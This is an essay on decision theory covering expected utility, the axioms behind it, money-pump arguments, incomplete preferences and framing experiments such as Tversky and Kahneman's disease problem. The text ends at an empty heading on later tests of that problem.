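# Decision theory as a guide to action: whether intuitive choices can be improved

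## What a decision problem is and what it means to solve one well

Decision theory studies how agents choose, and ought to choose, between acts whose results depend partly on things they do not know. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act; in most of the literature it is a single person. Economists, statisticians, psychologists, political scientists and philosophers all work on the subject, and Hansson (1994) remarks in *Decision Theory*, a non-technical overview for students, that it is not very unified.

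People make almost all of their choices without decision theory. The case for using it rests on the factual claim that people often choose worse unaided, judged by what they themselves want and know, than they would if they set out their options and compared the likely results. To check that claim, we first need to say what a decision problem consists of and what makes one answer to it better than another.

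### Acts, states and outcomes

A decision problem consists of the acts open to the agent, the possible states of the world, and the outcome of each act in each state. The states cover whatever matters to the choice but is outside the agent's control. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) uses an example from a textbook by Peterson, in which a homeowner can insure a $100,000 house against fire for $100. There are two acts (insure or don't) and two states (fire or no fire), so there are four outcomes, ranging from an intact house with nothing spent to no house and no money. In this framework, an act is a rule that assigns an outcome to every state.

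The acts on the list must be mutually exclusive. In Hansson's example, a man thinks he must choose between a morning lecture and an evening concert, until a friend points out that he could go to both. He therefore has three options, which are to attend only the lecture, only the concert, or both. If he might stay at home, he has four.

Staying at home belongs on the list because doing nothing is also an act. Its outcomes can differ from state to state, and the agent could have done otherwise. Contributors to LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, call it the null action. It is easy to miss, but an agent who faces a decision problem always takes one of the available acts, even without thinking about it. A patient who keeps putting off a decision about surgery may never experience a moment of choosing, yet each month of delay is a month without treatment, which may affect the illness.

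### Expected utility

The standard method for comparing acts uses probabilities, which express how likely the agent takes each state to be, and utilities, which represent how much the agent values each outcome. Amounts of money can't replace utilities because many people would take a million dollars for certain over an even chance of three million, though the gamble is worth $1.5 million on average. For someone with no savings, crazy88 suggests utilities of 0 for nothing, 1,000 for one million and 1,500 for three million. The gamble then has an average utility of 750, while the certain million has a utility of 1,000.

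The expected utility of an act is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(outcome of a in s), summed over all states s

The rule is to choose an act with the highest such sum. In an example with invented numbers, a patient must choose between an operation and waiting. The operation has a 0.8 probability of success, which the patient values at 90, and a 0.2 probability of failure, which the patient values at 20. Waiting is certain to lead to an outcome the patient values at 70.

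| | Operation would succeed (0.8) | Operation would fail (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | 90 | 20 | 76 |
| Wait | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Operating scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76, slightly more than the 70 for waiting, so the patient should have the operation. If the chance of success is p, the operation scores 20 + 70p, which equals 70 when p is 5/7, or about 0.71. Below that, the patient should wait. Knowing that the operation will "probably" work is therefore not enough to decide, because "probably" could mean 0.7, which favors waiting, or 0.8, which favors operating.

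The threshold also gives the number 70 its meaning. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring utility through gambles between a worst and a best outcome. The utility of any outcome in between depends on the chance of the best at which the agent is indifferent between the gamble and that outcome. If failure has a utility of 20 and success 90, assigning 70 to waiting means that the patient would be indifferent between waiting and an operation with a 5/7 chance of success.

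The end points of the scale are arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that utilities still represent the same preferences if they are all multiplied by a positive constant and any constant is added. With failure at 0 and success at 1, waiting becomes 0.71 and operating 0.8, so the patient still chooses the operation. But the ranking of outcomes alone doesn't settle the choice. If waiting had a utility of 85 on the original scale, it would still rank between failure and success, but it would beat the operation. The numbers also don't support comparisons between people, since two patients who both place waiting 5/7 of the way from failure to success may differ enormously in how much is at stake for them.

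The term P(s) makes no reference to the act, so the formula assumes that the states are independent of what the agent does. crazy88 illustrates the problem with a would-be coat thief who reasons that he should steal because he is better off with a coat whether or not he is charged. He ignores the fact that stealing makes a charge more likely. A smoker who took "long life" and "short life" as the states would make the same mistake. To avoid it within Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests redefining the states as ways in which the smoker's body is disposed to react to smoking. The columns in the table above also meet the independence requirement, because whether the operation *would* succeed does not depend on whether the patient has it. Columns headed "recovers" and "does not recover" would violate the requirement. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory drops it by letting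 the probability of each state depend on the act.

Suppose the patient has the operation and it fails. That is bad luck and doesn't make the choice a bad one. crazy88, again following Peterson, distinguishes the right decision, whose actual outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative, from the rational decision, which the agent has most reason to make at the time. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own force of 8,000 and won because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. His decision was right but irrational. Solving a decision problem well means deciding rationally in this sense, so good choices are harder to recognise than good results. Since a single outcome is little evidence of whether someone chooses well, we have to look at many choices or at the reasoning behind one.

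### Two meanings of "consequentialism"

The method is consequentialist in structure, because it values acts only through their outcomes. Consequentialism is also the name of an ethical theory, on which acts are right or wrong according to how good their outcomes are, but one can use the method without accepting that theory. Thoma's *Decision Theory* sets out a common reading of expected utility theory as an account of taking the appropriate means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. In Hansson's example, decision theorists try to tell a general how to win a war, but they don't usually regard it as their business whether he should be trying to win it. Ethical consequentialists put something specific in the place of utility, and many of them, according to Thoma, hold that agents ought to maximise expected moral goodness.

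The difference matters when someone offers a counterexample. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. Management can send in the only competent repairman, who would face a 0.9 risk of dying, or vent the gas, which would expose each of 10,000 neighbours to a 0.001 risk of dying. Sending him in leads to 0.9 expected deaths and venting the gas leads to 10, so anyone minimising expected deaths would send him in. Hansson thinks a rational person may refuse to do so, because it is unfair to put such a high risk on one person.

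This seems right as an objection to counting only deaths, but it is weaker as an objection to valuing acts by their outcomes, since the agent can count the unfairness as part of the outcome. Savage meant outcomes to include everything that might happen to the person. Thoma reports a rule from the philosopher James Joyce that the description of an outcome is incomplete if some further circumstance would change how much the agent wants it.

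But if any difference may go into the description of an outcome, an agent can excuse any set of choices by pointing to some difference between them, and the theory no longer rules anything out. Thoma reports the philosopher John Broome's answer that there are differences between outcomes that no rational agent may care about. Deciding which differences those are looks very much like making a judgement about ends, which the structural theory was supposed to leave open.

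### Normative, descriptive and prescriptive questions

The normative question is how an ideal agent, with perfect reasoning and unlimited computing power, would choose. The descriptive question is how real agents do choose, and the prescriptive question is how they can choose better. crazy88 illustrates how the three are connected with the sunk cost fallacy, in which people carry on with something because of what they have already spent on it. An ideal agent would consider only future results. Psychologists document how people depart from this norm, and some theorists recommend a little training in economics to help them follow it.

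An experiment can refute a descriptive theory, by Hansson's criterion, if it presents a decision problem in which most people act against the theory. The same experiment refutes a normative theory only if those people acted against it without being irrational. In practice, people tend to draw both conclusions together. Hansson explains that theorists are much like other people, so some of them will share the majority's convictions and conclude that the theory was wrong about rationality too. They may be right, but the number of subjects who acted against the theory doesn't show that they are.

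Thoma points out that expected utility could be a good standard for judging choices but a bad guide for making them, if most people are poor at working out their expected utilities and do better with heuristics, simple rules that ignore some of the available information. An agent who calculates nothing can still choose the act with the highest expected utility.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues, more strongly, that no single version of the theory can guide, assess and explain choices all at once. Buchak (2009), reviewing his book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, finds that claim mostly convincing but does not accept his further conclusion that the theory therefore cannot do even one of the three. She argues that we can fault someone for setting up a problem badly, for instance by overlooking an available act, even if they could not have used the theory to notice the mistake. On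 her view, a theory may be a sound standard for assessing choices even if it is not much use in making them.

### Intuitive solutions and where a choice can fail

An intuitive solution is the answer an agent reaches without explicit analysis of the decision problem. The patient in the example may well have one before hearing any of the numbers. Having an answer is no evidence that it is good, because doing nothing counts as an act, and so every agent ends up with some answer to every problem it faces, even one that tosses a coin. Whether to trust the answer depends on how well the mechanism that produced it works on problems of this kind. Feeling sure of the answer doesn't settle the matter either. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) note in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* that people often hold misconceptions with confidence.

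These economists call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals, but perfect reasoning, would choose differently. They later tested ways of detecting poor choices in experiments. They trace improvable choices to three sources.

An agent can misunderstand the options or their effects, which Bernheim and colleagues call characterization failure. For example, the doctor tells the patient a probability is 0.8, but the patient understands it as 0.6. The operation now seems to score only 62, so waiting seems better. Or the doctor also mentions a drug, but the patient doesn't register it as an option.

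An agent can also misjudge what matters and act on utilities that do not express its real aims, which is called judgment failure. Perhaps the patient chooses as though a failed operation were worth −60, when on reflection it is worth 20. With the value of 20, the operation scores 60. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove a case of judgment failure. Their example is the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give health too little weight. A critic might show that the drinkers care about health but never considered it, hold false beliefs about the risks, or don't grasp what those risks mean for the length and quality of their lives. But each of these is a misunderstanding of consequences. If someone knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, the critic can't cite any further facts to show that they are wrong.

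The remaining kind of failure is optimization failure, in which the agent understands the problem and is clear about its aims but still does not pick the best option. For example, a patient who considers only each act's worst possible outcome will compare 20 with 70 and choose to wait. Such cases are hard to detect from outside because the patient can answer every factual question about the operation correctly.

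A faulty process can still lead to the best choice. A patient who wrongly believes that the operation succeeds 95 times in 100 also chooses it, and it is the best option. But the process is unreliable, because at other odds the same error will lead to the wrong choice. A choice can also be reasonable but improvable. A shortcut may save enough effort to justify a somewhat worse choice. Bernheim and colleagues still count that choice as improvable, since someone with better means of working out the answer, or someone who could work it out once for many people, would do better. An outside aid can therefore help even people who already use their own time and attention sensibly.

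### From Ramsey to Simon

The idea of weighting results by their probability goes back to the seventeenth century and the study of parlour games. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed valuing a gamble by the average utility of its returns instead of the average returns (Zappia 2026, *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory*). The earliest versions used observable frequencies, such as those of dice rolls, as probabilities.

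Ramsey extended the method to beliefs about anything. He wrote his essay "Truth and Probability" in 1926, according to Suppes's *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*. It was published in 1931, after his death. In it he assumed that people do what they think is most likely to get them what they want, and he used their preferences to work out the strength of their beliefs and desires. This was descriptive psychology, but he soon changed his mind about its status. *Probability and Partial Belief*, his 1929 postscript, treats subjective probability as a condition of consistency.

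Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy a few axioms (conditions that rational preferences supposedly obey) chooses as if maximising expected utility. Their result assumes that the probabilities in each lottery are given. Savage dropped this assumption in 1954, with axioms under which an agent's preferences among acts determine both the probabilities and the utilities.

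All of this work concerns an agent that can fill in the table and do the sums. Herbert Simon thought that no real organism could. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he set out to replace the "global rationality" of economic man with rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. This position soon became known as bounded rationality. The size of the table supports his view, since ten uncertain yes-or-no facts make 1,024 states, and with five acts the table has 5,120 cells, each of which needs a utility.

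Real agents therefore solve a reduced problem. The operation table has two columns and leaves out the surgeon's experience, the cost, and how long the patient would be off work. Joyce counts using a reduced table as rational to the extent that the agent is justified in believing that the full table would give the same answer. Thoma suggests that a guide to action might set a lower standard, letting an agent settle for a small table whose answer is only close to the full table's, because deliberation also takes time and effort. Simon proposed satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough without searching for the best. Its weak point is the threshold for "good enough", which Hansson, discussing a version of the idea in ethics, finds difficult to set non-arbitrarily. Almost all decision theorists have continued to use maximising.

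Simon also questioned how much of deciding consists of choosing. He divided the process into finding occasions for a decision, finding possible courses of action, and choosing among them, and he argued that executives spend only a small fraction of their time on choosing. Mintzberg, Raisinghani and Théorêt later examined 25 decision processes and found that developing options dominated everything else in 21 of them. The formula for expected utility doesn't help until those options exist. Hansson calls this a serious indictment of decision theory, although he adds in its defence that the choice is what makes the process a decision. Still, a person who maximises expected utility flawlessly over a list that lacks the best available act could have chosen better.

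## Formal arguments that rational choice maximises expected utility

Simon doubted that people *can* maximise expected utility. One can also ask why they should want to. A common answer is that maximisers come out ahead on average over many gambles, but a patient who decides about an operation only once may care little about the average. The main argument in decision theory therefore rests on the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage. People disagree about the axioms and how theorists defend them, but hardly anyone disputes the proofs.

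### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, in which every outcome has a known probability. A ≽ B means that the agent likes A at least as much as B. If the reverse doesn't also hold, the agent strictly prefers A (A ≻ B), and if it does, the agent is indifferent (A ~ B). The expression pA + (1 − p)C stands for a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, where A and C may themselves be lotteries. Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, a critique of how people use such results, lists the four axioms in this form:

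| Axiom | In symbols, for all lotteries A, B, C | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | The agent can compare any two lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | The comparisons form a ranking. |
| Continuity | If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are p and q between 0 and 1 such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C | A high enough chance of the best beats the middle option, and a low enough chance loses to it. |
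| Independence | If A ≻ B and 0 < p < 1, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C | Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change the preference. |

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and the agent has preferences over all the lotteries on them. The theorem is that these preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome o a number, such that for all lotteries X and Y

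X ≽ Y exactly when Σ P_X(o) × u(o) ≥ Σ P_Y(o) × u(o).

The function u is unique except for its arbitrary scale and zero point, so any other function that works has the form a × u + b, where a > 0.

An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia helps show why the proof works. Someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam 0. Continuity ensures that some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is exactly as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

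Independence then lets us replace Bangkok, wherever it appears as a prize, with the lottery the agent likes equally well. A coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam becomes a 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 chance of Cardiff. Every lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to some chance of Cardiff, which equals the lottery's expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of Cardiff, they rank lotteries by expected utility. For example, they must prefer a 0.4 chance of Cardiff (with Amsterdam otherwise) to the coin toss, which gives a 0.375 chance. The reduction assumes that the agent doesn't care whether chances come in one stage or two, so it fails for someone who enjoys the suspense of a second draw.

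This gives the theorem a practical use. Someone who accepts the axioms can answer a few simple questions, such as what chance of Cardiff is as good as Bangkok for certain, and use the answers to work out what to choose in more complicated cases.

Some people reject Continuity because they think they would not accept any risk of death for $10, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that they would probably cross a road to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny risk of death. Independence is more controversial. Many people violate it in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles, and some of them think they are right to do so.

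### Savage's theorem

In most decisions, the probabilities are not given. A mountaineer may have good weather statistics for the region, but she has to judge whether they apply to the day of her climb. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain how Savage combined von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach with that of Ramsey and de Finetti, who had derived probabilities from betting behaviour by assuming that the value of money is proportional to its amount.

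Savage's counterpart to Independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the preference between them must not depend on what that shared outcome is. Pawitan and Lee illustrate it with four bets on a race:

| Bet | Horse A wins | Horse B wins | Horse C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f′ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g′ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

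Bets f and g pay the same as each other if C wins, and so do f′ and g′. The two pairs differ only in the size of that shared payment. Under the sure-thing principle, someone who prefers f to g must also prefer f′ to g′. Savage's example was a businessman who would buy a property if the Republicans won the next election and would also buy it if the Democrats won, so he should buy it without waiting for the result. Pawitan and Lee observe that this example fits a weaker principle better, since it has two acts and the sure-thing principle compares four.

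Savage inferred an agent's probabilities from their preferences about which event to stake a prize on. Someone who would rather win $100 if horse A wins than if a fair coin lands heads twice in a row considers A's victory more likely than two heads. If they would also rather bet on a single head than on A, their probability for A lies between 1/4 and 1/2. Bets on longer series of tosses narrow the range further. One of Savage's axioms ensures that the size of the prize does not affect these comparisons, and another ensures that the agent can divide the states as finely as the method needs.

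Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among acts satisfy all his axioms, there is exactly one probability function P, and a utility function u fixed up to scale and zero point, such that the agent prefers acts with a higher Σ P(s) × u(outcome in s). Such an agent therefore has probabilities for everything that matters to the choice, even if they have never thought of them as numbers.

Savage's theorem requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, and some of these assignments make no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is lemonade, which is nicer on a hot day. Savage's axioms require outcomes whose value does not depend on the state, so the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather". But then the agent must also have preferences about an act that yields "lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. This is a bigger problem for the claim that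 preferences alone reveal beliefs than for choosing among real acts.

### Money pumps

Neither theorem shows that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. The best-known argument that they should is the money pump, in which an agent with inconsistent preferences pays money and gets nothing in return. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic who has been offered a full professorship (A). Her dean could instead offer an associate professorship with slightly higher pay (B) or an assistant professorship with even higher pay (C). She prefers A to B and B to C because of the prestige, but C to A because the difference in pay is large.

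Suppose the dean charges £1 for each swap. She starts with A and pays £1 for C, since she prefers C to A. She pays another £1 for B, and another £1 to return to A. She now has her original contract and is £3 poorer, and the dean can repeat the swaps.

However, this only works on someone who doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows that there will be three offers and that a refusal ends the trading. She can see that once she holds B, she will pay to return to A. Trading C for B would therefore leave her with A and £3 less, which is worse than stopping at C. So she pays £1 to trade A for C, which she prefers, and refuses the next offer.

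Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence, in which accepting any offer ends the trading. The academic again starts with A and knows all three offers in advance. To predict her choices, we start at the last offer and work backwards:

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses, she foresees | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: swap A for C | C | A | Accept |
| Second: swap A for B | B | C | Accept |
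| First: pay £1 and keep A | A, £1 poorer | B | Accept |

She pays at the first offer, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three. She made no error of foresight, so Gustafsson blames the cycle in her preferences.

*Money Pump with Foresight*, by Rabinowicz, described an earlier pump that also exploited agents who look ahead, because the exploiter persisted after a refusal. But the argument assumed that these agents would trust their own future rationality even after an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz removed this weakness in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* by making each recommended choice end the trading. The agent then only has to trust that she will go on choosing rationally as long as she has done so up to that point.

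Gustafsson's argument still needs other assumptions. The academic must prefer A to B enough to give up some small sum for it. It must be irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. Her choice at each offer must depend only on what she can still get, not on what she has already turned down, an assumption he calls decision-tree separability. He also assumes that rational preferences must not lead to such a loss in any possible situation, so the argument does not depend on how many deans behave like this.

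Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the loss doesn't show the preferences to be irrational if an agent's choices are judged by her preferences among whole outcomes. By that standard, every contract the academic could end up with is worse than another one. Losing £1 looks irrational because we assume that she has a more basic desire to keep her money. But she could satisfy that desire by refusing a trade at the right moment and otherwise keep her cyclic preferences. Thoma concludes that agents need to satisfy the axioms only if they want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across contexts. This makes the argument narrower, but it still applies to anyone who wants to make plans and carry them out.

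### Hammond's argument from decision trees

In the 1970s and 1980s the economist Peter Hammond defended Independence by considering choices that unfold in stages. He assumed that behaviour may be explained only by its consequences, so an agent facing the same lotteries should make the same choice whether she picks one at the start or reaches it through several steps. He also assumed that at each later step the agent chooses as if the rest of the decision tree were the whole problem.

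Suppose a decision tree leads with probability p to a choice between A and B, and otherwise to C. An agent who prefers A to B will take A if they reach the choice, whatever C is. At the start, the available plans are the lotteries pA + (1 − p)C and pB + (1 − p)C. If the agent's ranking of these plans must match the choice they would make later, they must prefer the first lottery, as Independence requires.

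One of Gustafsson's examples shows what can happen to someone who violates the independence axiom. She prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million, since she may get nothing either way. Suppose she has a 2/3 chance of being offered the choice between the certain $1 million and the even chance of $3 million, and a 1/3 chance of getting nothing. At the start, she wants to take the gamble if she is offered the choice, because that would give her a 1/3 chance of $3 million overall instead of a 2/3 chance of $1 million. But once she is offered the choice, she will take the certain $1 million.

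If she foresees this, she will pay $100 to have someone bind her to the gamble, although she could follow the same plan for free. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because the sirens' song would change what he wanted. Her ranking of lotteries never changes, but she still has to protect herself against her later choice.

Edward McClennen and Mark Machina rejected the assumption that an agent must choose afresh at each step. On McClennen's view, a resolute agent makes the best plan at the start and sticks to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that it is hard to see what it would mean to choose against one's own preferences at the later step. It argues that if the agent values keeping to her plans, the description of the outcomes should include that value. She would then prefer the planned gamble when she reached it, so her plan and her preferences would not conflict.

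I don't count the tree argument as a separate proof of Independence, because its premise about later choices is so close to the axiom. Both exclude any influence from things that could have happened but didn't, so someone who rejects the axiom because they care about those things has the same reason to reject the premise. But the argument does show that violating Independence has a practical drawback, since an agent who is not resolute may have to pay to restrict their own choices.

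### Caring about the spread of outcomes

Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* defends agents who reject the sure-thing principle. Under expected utility theory, an agent can be cautious only by having utilities that make the better outcomes worth less. On her view, an agent may also care about how an act's possible outcomes are spread, so that a chance of something bad counts for more than its probability. She adds a risk function r, which turns the probability of doing better into a weight. If an act leads to a worse outcome with utility w or a better one with utility b, and p is the probability of the better one, its risk-weighted value is

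w + r(p) × (b − w).

This is ordinary expected utility when r(p) = p, but an agent with r(p) = p² is cautious. For the patient in the earlier example, a failed operation was worth 20, a successful one 90, and waiting 70. An operation with a 0.8 chance of success had an expected utility of 76. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is 20 + 0.64 × (90 − 20) = 64.8, which is less than the value of waiting, so the patient should wait. The three numbers must measure how much the patient values the outcomes themselves. If they came from asking about gambles in the standard way, they would already include the patient's caution.

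According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Buchak proves that agents who satisfy a weakened version of Savage's axioms choose as if maximising this quantity. They are therefore consistent in a precise sense, but they can face problems when they choose in stages. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser never has reason to turn down free evidence that may bear on a decision. Agents who violate the sure-thing principle will sometimes pay to avoid such evidence. Buchak accepts this and argues that what is rational for gaining knowledge can differ from what is rational for getting what one wants.

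If someone still cares about the worst case after reflection, her theory lets them say so directly without distorting how much they value each outcome. But it adds a function that someone has to measure, and two patients with the same beliefs and values may now need different advice.

### Must an agent be able to compare everything?

Of the axioms, completeness looks least like a requirement of rationality. Thornley gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, even after a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg, so they instead have what philosophers call a preferential gap. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that such gaps are very common in ordinary life and that the orthodox theory offers no guidance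 to people who have them.

Thornley was responding to writers on AI safety who had claimed that "coherence theorems" prove that agents will pursue dominated strategies unless they maximise expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley went through the theorems these writers cited and found none that proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems aren't about dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments are, but they depend on assumptions that one can deny.

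Suppose the owner of the egg can swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they cost her a dollar. Thornley replies that she doesn't have to make both, because she can adopt a policy of never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. She then won't accept the egg minus a dollar after giving up the egg. If her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers, the policy protects her from every money pump of this kind without making her act against a preference.

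Gustafsson has a pump that is meant to leave her no way out. The owner of the egg gets four offers in turn, and accepting one ends the trading:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If she refuses them all, she keeps the egg for free. She could accept or refuse the fourth offer, so refusing the third risks getting the album minus a dollar, with no prospect of anything she prefers to the album. She would therefore accept the third. At the second offer she has to compare the egg minus $2 with the album, and again could accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer thus risks losing $2 with no prospect of anything she prefers to the egg minus $1, so she pays the dollar.

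Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. Once she has refused to pay $1, she will not pay $2, so she can safely refuse the first offer. Gustafsson would object that the options she has turned down are sunk costs and should not affect what she does next. But attending to sunk costs is a mistake when it makes people give up something they prefer, and she gives up nothing she prefers here. Thornley seems to be right that people don't have to complete their preferences to avoid exploitation. This weakens Gustafsson's defence of the other axioms, much of which assumes Completeness, but it does not help the academic, because the pump against cyclic preferences works without Completeness.

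Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, attack gaps without using exploitation. They rely on two principles about when one lottery is better than another. Under negative dominance, a lottery can be better only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one possible outcome of the other. Under a weak form of the ex ante Pareto principle, a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. The two can collide when a fair coin decides what Ann and Ben receive:

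| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann: egg and $1; Ben: album | Ann: album; Ben: egg and $1 |
| Lottery 2 | Both: egg | Both: album |

In Lottery 1, each of them has an even chance of getting the album or the egg with a dollar. In Lottery 2, each has an even chance of getting the album or the egg alone. Lottery 1 gives both of them better prospects, so it is better by the Pareto principle. But if the egg and the album are incomparable even with the extra dollar, then one of each is plausibly not better than two eggs or two albums. In that case, no outcome of Lottery 1 is better than any outcome of Lottery 2, so Lottery 1 is not better by negative dominance. If the egg and the album were comparable, the two principles would not conflict here.

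The argument concerns gaps in what is good for people and needs some further assumptions, so it doesn't directly apply to a single person who can't rank two holidays. *Share the Sugar* (2024), an earlier version by the same philosophers, presents the result as showing that the two principles are incompatible if values are incomparable. Someone more confident of the gaps than of the principles could therefore give up one of the principles.

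People can often use expected utility even when their preferences are incomplete. One approach represents an unsettled agent by a set of utility functions and rules out an act if another does at least as well on all of them and better on some. If the patient can only say that waiting is worth between 60 and 74, the operation, at 76, is still the better choice. If the range extends to 80, the method rules out neither act.

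### What counts as the same outcome

All these arguments assume that we can tell when an agent faces the same outcome twice. The academic could deny that her preferences form a cycle by saying that "A when I could have had C" is a different outcome from "A when I could have had B". This is the earlier difficulty about describing outcomes. If the descriptions are fine enough, almost any behaviour satisfies the axioms.

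Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them. He discusses someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. When the only options are mountaineering and staying at home, however, this person prefers mountaineering, because staying would be cowardly. The person may reasonably care about cowardice, so staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from just staying at home. The mere presence of another option doesn't make an outcome different in this way.

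Like Broome's answer, the proposal relies on a judgement about ends. A person checking their own choices can partly avoid this by writing down what matters to them before choosing, and then seeing whether a distinction that would excuse an inconsistency was on the list.

### Consistent goals and beliefs can still be bad

The axioms constrain how preferences relate to one another. They don't require anyone to want good things or to believe what the evidence supports. Someone who cares only about collecting bottle tops can satisfy all of them. So can a patient who gives an operation a 0.01 chance of success despite the surgeon's long record of successes, as long as the patient's choices are all consistent with that probability. Savage's theorem implies that this patient has a unique probability function and would maximise expected utility even while turning down an operation that would probably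 help.

The axioms also do not determine how to repair an inconsistency. If the academic accepts that her preferences should not form a cycle, she knows at least one of the three must change. To find out which, she has to think about how much prestige and pay matter to her.

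## Laboratory experiments on how people choose unaided

Gustafsson's academic, whose preferences run in a circle, is fictional. Psychologists test whether real people's preferences are consistent by giving them the same decision problem in two forms, or asking about the same preference in two ways, and comparing the answers. People with a settled ranking of the options would give matching answers.

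### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs for fighting it. The programs' outcomes were described as lives saved to one group of 152 students and as deaths to another group of 155.

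| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| Deaths | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

Both groups faced the same acts, with the same outcomes and probabilities. If 400 of the 600 people die, 200 survive, so the two sure options are the same. Both gambles give a 1/3 probability that all 600 survive and a 2/3 probability that all 600 die.

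Expected utility theory allows either answer. If u gives the utility of each number of survivors, the sure option is better when u(200) is greater than 1/3 × u(600) + 2/3 × u(0). This inequality may well hold for someone who is cautious with lives, but the wording does not affect whether it holds. A shift in preference caused only by the description is called a framing effect. Tversky and Kahneman also observed the same shift among physicians and university faculty.

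Each student in the experiment answered only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. But 72% chose the sure option under one wording and only 22% under the other, so if the two groups were alike, at least half of students like these would change their answer with the wording.

### Do the two wordings mean the same thing?

The proof that the versions are equivalent depends on the numbers being exact. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean *at least* 200, and "400 people will die" can mean at least 400. On this reading, the sure option in the first version saves 200 people or more, the sure option in the second saves 200 or fewer, and the gamble saves an average of 200 in both. Anyone trying to save the most people would then choose as the majorities did. Subjects were told to treat the scientific estimates as exact, but the sure options mention only some of the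 600 people, while the gambles account for all of them.

David Mandel tested this explanation in experiments published in 2014. The framing effect disappeared when he specified that the numbers were exact and came back when he wrote "at least". He also found that most people read the numbers in the standard version as lower bounds. In a 2016 study, Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin used examples and quizzes to teach subjects that everyone not mentioned in the sure option has the opposite fate. Yet subjects who understood it that way still showed a clear framing effect.

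The "at least" reading is also less natural in a version with money that Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, described in the textbook chapter *Laboratory Experiments*. One group imagined receiving $1,000 and chose between a certain $500 more and an even chance of another $1,000. The other group imagined receiving $2,000 and chose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both cases the sure option leaves the person $1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves them either $1,000 or $2,000 richer. In the first group 84% chose the sure option, compared with 31% in the second. Ambiguous numbers may therefore explain some, perhaps much, of the shift in the disease problem, but they are unlikely to explain framing effects in general.

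### Later tests of the disease problem

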